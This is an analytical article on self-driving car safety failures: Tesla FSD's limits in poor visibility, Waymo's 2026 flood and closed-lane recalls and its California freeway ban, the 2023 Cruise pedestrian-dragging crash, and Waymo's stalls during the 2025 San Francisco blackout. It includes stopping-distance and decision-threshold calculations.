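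Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It developed a "degradation detection system" for the camera-only design. This software is meant to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

Poor visibility is hard for Tesla's software to detect because an image in which glare hides a stopped truck can look much like one of an empty road. To infer that part of the scene is hidden, the software has to use other clues, such as low contrast or missing lane markings. Those clues come from the same cameras, and the software has no radar or lidar readings to check them against.

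A more sensitive detector catches more of the dangerous cases but also gives more false alarms. In an invented example, visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. If about ten out of eleven alerts are false, a driver will probably start to ignore them.

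NHTSA has asked Tesla for the actual figures, including correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the software. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, is more likely to miss a silent yellow message, though Tesla may have had good reasons for the change, particularly if many alerts were false.

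### How long a human takes to step in

Even a correct alert can come too late. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres per second, so if the driver takes five seconds to regain control, the car travels about 140 metres before braking starts. Braking to a stop on a flat, dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 takes another 56 metres.

The table shows how reaction time affects the total. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car could stop within 100 metres, a plausible visibility in fog.

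| Who reacts | Reaction time | Total stopping distance from 100 km/h | Highest speed for stopping in 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that detects the obstacle | 0.5 s | 70 m | 122 km/h |
| Driver who is watching the road | 1.5 s | 98 m | 101 km/h |
| Driver who needs five seconds | 5 s | 195 m | 58 km/h |
| Driver who needs ten seconds | 10 s | 334 m | 34 km/h |

If an alert comes two seconds before impact and the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, half a second remains for braking, and the car still hits the obstacle at about 87 km/h. To give a driver five seconds in this fog, the system would have to slow the car to 58 km/h before anything appeared ahead. A warning alone doesn't slow the car, so NHTSA has also asked whether FSD brakes or slows before it disengages, and how long each step takes from when an obscured area comes into view until the alert.

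Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a driving simulator for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). When the car prompted them to resume driving in non-urgent situations, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Typical times on the road should be shorter, because people react faster in an emergency and an FSD driver is supposed to be watching already, but a safety system still has to allow for slow responses.

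Drivers find it hard to keep watching a system that is usually right. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a car that almost never makes a mistake is a similar task. NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, covered 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and NHTSA linked this type of crash to drivers who had disengaged from driving. These figures don't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because they exclude trips that ended safely.

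Improving the software can leave drivers less prepared to intervene. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions with its latest version but gives no baseline. If a driver previously had to step in once a week, a 25-fold drop would make it about twice a year. The car would be much safer as long as the driver still caught those two cases, but the driver would have far less practice and much less reason to expect them.

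Tesla's publicity may also encourage drivers to relax. In its letter, NHTSA asks about 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's reply to a driver who asked whether he could text while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another is Musk's post of a video in which a driver makes espresso and says he could take a nap. Tesla does state on its website, in a footnote in smaller print, that FSD requires active supervision.

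Even an attentive driver can't always compensate for glare, because low sun can blind a person and a camera at the same moment. According to the police, the sun blinded the driver in Arizona. Handing over control helps most when the driver can see something the car can't.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Most companies building self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar or radar. Newsday notes that Musk has dismissed lidar as unnecessary. Lidar also costs more than cameras. Low cost matters to Tesla's argument because it lets the company put the same sensors in millions of private cars and learn from what they record.

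Tesla says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or roughly 200 million miles a day, presumably including miles that people drive themselves. At that rate, the fleet would encounter about twice a day an event that happens once every 100 million miles, while Waymo's would encounter one about twice a year. From this, Tesla concludes that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

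That conclusion doesn't follow from the mileage. Tesla has to find the useful moments in its recordings before it can train on them, and by its own account it had trouble identifying even crashes consistently. More recordings of glare could teach the software to recognise glare and slow down, but they can't help it detect a truck that the camera failed to capture.

Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" breakthrough eliminates the degradation from glare in its cameras, according to NHTSA. The general idea is to use the sensor's raw readings, which can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. That could help when the sun makes part of a picture too bright, but it should help much less in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or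 which cars had it, and the agency has since asked for the test results.

Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which one to use when their readings conflict. Tests by Park and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since iced-over cameras made detection worse. But the researchers largely fixed the problem by having the software check the camera against lidar and radar, which a car with only cameras can't do.

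Radar would help most with the failure NHTSA describes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Sun glare doesn't affect radar, and fog and dust affect it very little. As the tests in snow showed, radar is much better at detecting cars than pedestrians, so in Arizona it might have detected the 4Runner even if it missed Story. Radar wouldn't guarantee detection, though. NHTSA began its Autopilot investigation after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles, and most of those crashes happened before Tesla started removing radar.

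Tesla limits its robotaxi hours in Austin, and Musk says the main obstacle to driving later is avoiding hard-to-see pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar and radar would solve this. Lidar probably would help, because it supplies its own light and can detect objects on a dark street, but it is less of a remedy for fog and dust, which can scatter laser pulses much as snowflakes do. Waymo's chief executive goes further and says cameras alone can't support full autonomy, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, but Waymo has a commercial interest in that view because it built its business on cars that don't rely on cameras alone.

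Tesla may hold the most relevant evidence. During the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records and internal messages behind it. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla tested or found. NHTSA has also requested any comparisons of performance in poor visibility before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone. Testing with and without radar on the same roads, in the same glare and fog, would settle much of the argument.

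### With nobody at the wheel

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The visibility investigation covers only the supervised versions of FSD. A clearer, earlier alert might resolve that case for private cars, but it would not help in a Cybercab, where the passenger cannot take over the driving.

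A driverless car avoids the slowest step in the table, the five seconds a driver needs to take over. It can brake half a second after it detects an obstacle, so it could travel much faster in the same fog than a car that relies on a driver to take over. This holds only if its sensors detect the obstacle, since there is no driver to see one they miss.

False alarms are also more serious in a driverless car. A mistaken alert that would annoy the driver of a private Tesla could make a driverless car slow down or stop unnecessarily in traffic. Tesla would therefore have to set the threshold to account for the fact that both false alarms and missed detections can cause a crash.

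Tesla can avoid some of the risk by restricting when and where the cars run. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that its Austin service closes at 11 p.m. This reduces how much the cars drive in the dark. Glare is harder to schedule around because low sun often coincides with the morning and evening rush. The Arizona crash, for example, happened just after 5 p.m.

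## Waymo's flooded roads and closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo's cars have the lidar and radar that Tesla's lack, but in 2026 they repeatedly drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes. In at least one incident, the software had detected the hazard before the car drove into it, so better sensors would not have prevented it.

### Water the car had already detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

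Waymo reported the defect to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It wrote that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that might be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, every Waymo car then capable of driving without a human.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, but its account of the event shows roughly what went wrong. In San Antonio, the software detected the hazard but failed when it had to decide whether to stop. On the snowy mountain and in the Tesla crashes, the main difficulty was detecting the hazard at all.

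Slowing down was a poor compromise because a flood is just as deep for a slow car. Lower speed helps on a thin film of water, where fast-moving tyres can lose contact with the road. It also gives the car more time, but that is useful only if the car can check the water again and still stop. At 40 mph on flat, wet asphalt, a car needs about 42 metres to stop, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a reaction time of half a second. If the software detected the water from farther away than that, the car could have stopped before reaching it.

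### When a car should stop for water

A simple model shows how cautious the software should be. Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, S the cost of a needless stop, and L the cost of driving into impassable water. Driving on has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S, because the stop is needless only if the car could have got through. The car should therefore stop when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × S, which rearranges to:

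p > S ÷ (S + L)

If driving in is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The threshold depends heavily on that ratio.

| Cost of driving in, relative to a needless stop | Stop if the chance of impassable water exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

Waymo's recall report describes the water in San Antonio as "potentially untraversable" but gives no probability. The phrase presumably means more than one chance in a thousand. If it meant a 5% chance, driving on made sense only if entering deep water was less than 19 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, which is hard to believe when the car may be carrying passengers.

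Stopping on a fast road also risks a collision from behind, as on the mountain. Waymo said the defect affects higher-speed roads, so its software may have given too much weight to that danger. This is a guess, and the software may not have compared the risks of stopping and of driving on at all.

A low threshold also causes needless stops, because the car can't easily distinguish a flood from a puddle. From a distance, muddy water 10 centimetres deep looks much like water 60 centimetres deep. In an invented example, a fleet meets 5,000 stretches of standing water during a storm. The software recognises 4,000 of them as shallow but can't judge the other 1,000, of which 4 are impassable. The probability p that an unclear stretch is impassable is therefore 0.4%, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so the cars stop at all 1,000. They avoid the 4 impassable stretches but stop needlessly at the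 other 996.

In the model, this is still worthwhile, since driving into four floods would do as much harm as 4,000 needless stops. But the model assumes that every stop does the same harm. Hundreds of stationary cars in one city would block traffic and delay ambulances, so each additional stop would do more harm than the last. If a needless stop became a hundredth as bad as driving into a flood, the threshold would rise to 1%, and the cars would drive through all 1,000 unclear stretches, including the four impassable ones.

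Better information would help more than adjusting the threshold. The car could check whether vehicles ahead are getting through, or whether its map shows a dip under a bridge. The more stretches of road the software can confidently classify, the fewer needless stops the car makes at the same level of safety.

### Atlanta floods before the warning

As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its cars' maps on the day of the San Antonio incident. These changes narrowed the cars' operational design domain to exclude more of the times and places in which a fast road might flood, but they did not improve the cars' decisions about flooded roads. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could apply the changes to the whole fleet that day.

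A month later, on 20 May, storms flooded roads in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, one of the signals Waymo uses to plan its operations. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. The company told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that this was the only vehicle it had to recover, though the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

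One of those was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, who got stuck three times. First the car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out on its own. It then got stuck in the right-hand lane under a bridge, while cars were getting through in the left-hand lane, where the water was lower. The trip, which would normally have taken 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, and a human driver had to finish it.

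The second of these incidents looks like a different failure from the one in San Antonio. The car would presumably have slowed down if it had detected deep water, so the software probably missed the water or underestimated its depth. This rests on one passenger's account, but if it is right, a lower threshold for stopping might not have helped. The first incident also shows that pulling over isn't always safe in a flood, since the place where the car tries to stop may be under water.

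By 21 May, Waymo had paused service in five cities. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April, and Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston were now paused too. Waymo's paid service covered 11 cities at the time. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". He expects Waymo to need more data from flooded roads, probably including a lot of driving with a human at the wheel or supervising.

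Pausing service across a city is also a stop-or-go decision. If Waymo waits for an official alert, the flood may come first, as it did in Atlanta, but pausing whenever heavy rain is possible would leave customers without rides on many days when nothing floods. Some floods also aren't caused by weather. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer.

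Waymo still had no permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy. Later that month, Waymo said it was working on further software updates. It appears to have had no final remedy by early December.

### Thirteen closed lanes in spring

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May, according to the version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted on 2 July. These zones might seem easier to handle than floods, because crews mark them with signs and cones and often plan them in advance.

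The first six times the cars entered closed construction zones were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It did not say how many of the cars each problem affected.

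The second cause is a bad decision, much like the one in San Antonio. Suppose a truck ahead brakes suddenly while the lane beside the car is closed. The closed lane may be almost empty, so a planner that sets too low a penalty for crossing the cones will rate moving over as the safest choice. But if the penalty is extremely high, the car might hit the truck when it could have swerved into an empty closed lane. The right penalty depends on whether people are working in the closed lane, and the car may not be able to see them.

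Waymo restricted its freeway driving again on 19 May. Its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the first version of the NHTSA filing is dated 17 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system. Unlike the flood recall, this one soon had a full remedy. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

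The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. When the software detected that a car might be in a construction zone, the update also made the car slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. The June repair was much broader than the interim flood remedy because it covered detection, decision and recovery.

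### The closed-lane failures return

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again after the repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the new recall documents, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. That made 24 entries in seven months, and Waymo says none caused a collision or injury.

California's regulators paid particular attention to two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past police running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a widely shared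 video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order took effect on 11 November, department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the broadcaster KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It became public on 17 November, which some accounts give as the date of the ban. The order restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits in California, one for commercial service and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

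Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued its service on city streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

On 19 November the company filed two more recalls with NHTSA, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says a car may enter and keep driving in under "unusual circumstances". The remedy is to keep the cars off freeways until the company has finished a repair.

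The vehicle counts in news reports differ because they come from different recalls. The June figure of 3,871 includes only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a human. The November figure of 4,488 includes fifth- and sixth-generation cars, and Rivers takes it to be the whole driverless fleet.

| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
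| May | 3,791 | Slows for a flooded road but doesn't stop | Tighter weather limits and changed maps; no final remedy found |
| June | 3,871 | Enters closed freeway lanes | Software update completed on 29 June |
| November | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes and keeps driving | No driverless freeway trips; repair in development |
| November | 4,488 | Doesn't stay stopped for police signals | Software update completed on 6 November |

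### Staying stopped for a police officer

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car obeyed the officer's signals at first, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to NHTSA's recall notice, as summarised in 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), the cars stop for an officer's gesture but may not remain stopped. The recall applies to software that predates a 17 September update.

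This probably happened because the software stopped following the instruction once it could no longer detect the person giving it. A human driver knows that an officer's "stop" still applies when a bus passes between them. A car that bases its decisions mainly on what it can currently detect needs a way to store the instruction and a rule for when it expires. If the instruction expires too early, the car drives into the intersection, and if it never expires, the car may stay stopped long after the officer has left.

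Waymo's cars had earlier made a similar mistake with school buses, responding correctly at first and then failing to keep waiting. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a bus, or were about to stop, but drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm.

Most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a software update to fix the problem, according to Claims Journal. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether the update had failed.

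Waymo finished installing the police-signal update on 6 November, the same day its car tried to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280. As far as anyone outside Waymo can tell, the two incidents have different causes. An officer standing in an intersection and a patrol car slowing a freeway both mean drivers should wait, but they look very different, so software that has learned to recognise one may not recognise the other.

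### Isolated incidents or an imminent hazard

Waymo and the California DMV describe the freeway incidents differently. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that after the June recall, Waymo called its performance around freeway construction zones "an area of improvement". In November, Waymo described the latest events as "largely isolated incidents" and noted that the Route 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions. It also cites its overall crash record. Groveman told the Associated Press that the DMV had found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

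Waymo is right that such entries are rare. If its fleet still covered about four million miles a week, as it did early in the year, the 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November work out to about one every two million miles. But only some of those miles were on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile must be higher. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and it would help to know how often.

The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If one entry in 50 ended in a collision, there would still be about a 62% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. A collision could also be very serious. At 65 mph on flat, dry asphalt, even a car that reacts in half a second needs about 76 metres to stop, and construction workers don't expect traffic in a closed lane.

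Five cars entered closed lanes on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Assuming the autumn total includes the three cars on Route 101, those four days account for 18 of the 24 entries. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that confuses one is likely to confuse others until the company intervenes. The DMV therefore has good reason to treat the incidents as a pattern, even though each car made its own mistake.

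### Why restrictions are quick and repairs are slow

Waymo changed its weather limits and maps on the same day that the car in San Antonio drove into the flood. It restricted freeway driving a day after the Bay Area entries, but took another four weeks to begin installing the software repair. A company can restrict where its cars drive without understanding exactly what went wrong, but to repair the software, engineers have to find the cause, correct it and check that the change hasn't made the cars worse at something else.

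A restriction works better when the company can tell in advance where the hazard will be. Keeping the cars off all freeways prevents every freeway incident but makes trips slower. Floods are much harder to avoid because Waymo has to predict which roads will flood and when. It can use forecasts and the locations of low-lying roads, but it will still fail to predict some floods, and then the only protection is the car's ability to detect water and stop.

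Planned construction is only partly predictable. Waymo can put a scheduled closure on its maps, but crews may start late, move the cones or close a lane for an emergency. A map can also make matters worse if the software relies on it too heavily and treats construction missing from it as open road.

A repair that works in the situations engineers have studied can still fail in others, because a single name, such as "closed lane", covers many different situations. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Better information about planned closures would help with the first problem but might do little for a car that crosses a line of cones to avoid another hazard.

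It can also take months to find out whether a repair worked. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the first entry into a closed lane in the autumn count came 14 weeks later, on 1 October. At the autumn rate, there would have been about 27 entries in those 14 weeks. Waymo may have changed the software or increased its freeway driving in the meantime, or road crews may have started setting up closures differently. The November recall may also list only the more recent events. An outsider who doesn't know which of these happened can't tell whether the June repair worked for a while or the cars didn't meet the situations that would have exposed its weaknesses.

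The DMV will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. Given the quiet summer, another few months without an incident would not be convincing on their own. Waymo could provide stronger evidence by testing its cars on many arrangements of signs, cones and patrol cars, including some its engineers did not use when designing the fix.

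## Two San Francisco failures of stopping: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

Waymo's cars kept driving in floods and closed freeway lanes when they should have stopped, but two earlier failures in San Francisco began after the cars had stopped. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stalled in the road while waiting for remote staff to tell them they could go.

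### The Cruise crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman then entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to work out what its car had done and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators afterwards. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of the technical one redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports' timelines. The table lists the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

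| Time (seconds) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
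| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, 20 feet further on | 0 |

The software correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the car's lane in time, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Speeding up also meant the car would have had less time to react if she had suddenly turned back.

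Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan showed a possible collision. But the software checked those paths only against the Cruise car's own route, so a likely crash in the next lane did not make it slow down. It then began to lose track of her as she tumbled over the Nissan. The car finally braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

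Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started to brake as she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. But with a reaction time of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, it would still have hit her at about 13 mph.

Braking when the Nissan hit her would have given the car much more room to stop. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even then, but this seems inconsistent with its own figures. At 17.6 mph, a car that reacts in half a second needs about 8 metres to stop on a dry road, and the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from the point where it hit her. A human driver might well have hit her too, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to something unexpected at night. But the Cruise car could have braked in time if its software had treated the collision in the next lane as a danger.

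### Why the car moved again

The woman was already badly hurt when the car first stopped. It then stayed still for only a twentieth of a second.

Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision partly by working out where the car had been hit. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The software treated a side collision as less severe, so the car would pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic and reach a minimal risk condition.

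The software located the impact using the object's last recorded position. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar. The sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car.

The stored map also had the wrong label for the edge of the car's lane. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but because of the wrong label, the software kept looking for a place to stop. Exponent identified the side-impact error as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. The software's failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

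The car had other signs that something was wrong. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and her body resisted the car's motion enough to make a front wheel spin. The car eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Pulling over normally makes a crash scene safer, but here it injured the woman further because the software was wrong about where she was. Koopman argues that a car shouldn't move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He recommends a short wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging her.

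The stopping rule from the flood example supports waiting. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. The chance is surely higher than that when a car has just hit an unidentified object and lost track of it. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because the public had criticized them for blocking traffic.

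Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the collision software. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the updated version. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, but at that rate a fleet covering four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

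### What Cruise left out

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff who met NHTSA and the California DMV that day relied on a video of the crash to show what had happened. Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the staff did not point out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it sent NHTSA that afternoon and out of another report ten days after the crash.

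Meanwhile, Cruise kept driverless cars with the same collision software on the road for about three weeks. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Two months later, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

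Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

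### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. The cars sometimes also send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

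The city held a hearing on the failure in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported that just over 800 Waymo cars had entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. and stalled 1,593 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says the stalls lasted two minutes or more. The cars stalled about twice each on average, so the accounts that describe more than 1,500 stalled cars are wrong. There was about one stall for every four dark signals the cars crossed, although some of the stalls may have happened elsewhere.

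Stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand more than 60 times, and emergency staff moved at least two of the cars themselves. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

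Waymo did not suspend service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Waymo later told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, but their decision to make cars send a request before crossing worked only when few cars did so at once.

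### How quickly a queue can grow

The average number of busy remote staff is the number of requests per hour, multiplied by the seconds each answer takes, divided by 3,600. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, about 8 staff are busy on average. Requests cluster by chance, so the company needs more staff than this average. With 15 people on duty and requests arriving at random, fewer than 3% of requests would have to wait.

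If a blackout makes each of the 1,000 cars request help every two minutes, the company needs 250 people to answer. Suppose it has 70, and each car drives for 90 seconds after an answer before requesting help again. The staff can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes and spends five of those minutes waiting. At any moment, about 720 cars are in the queue, 70 are getting an answer and 210 are driving.

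Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty in February 2026. If it had as many that day and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have handled 8,400 requests an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed successfully all day. The number of signals alone therefore can't explain the backlog. Many requests may have arrived within a few minutes, answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or fewer people may have been available. Cars could also have sent several requests from one intersection. The remedy depends on the cause, since extra staff help little if a single confusing intersection takes several minutes to assess.

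Waymo disclosed at the hearing that its remote assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called for the hearing, objected to relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage and that the company could add assistants as demand rose. Distance probably wasn't the main problem, since a signal delay of a fraction of a second matters little when a car is stuck for minutes. But Waymo would not say how many people it had added for surges, so the city couldn't judge whether they would be enough.

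### When the whole fleet needs help

Companies can plan for independent failures because the number happening at once usually stays near its average. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help in 1% of minutes, for unrelated reasons such as a blocked driveway or a double-parked truck. On average, 8 cars need help at once. Twenty staff would almost always be enough, because more than 20 cars need help in fewer than one minute in 10,000.

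Suppose instead that the cars need help only during a blackout, which covers 1% of minutes, and that all 800 need it at once. The average is still 8 cars at a time, but 20 staff would leave 780 cars waiting. An annual count of requests would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a company is ready for an emergency.

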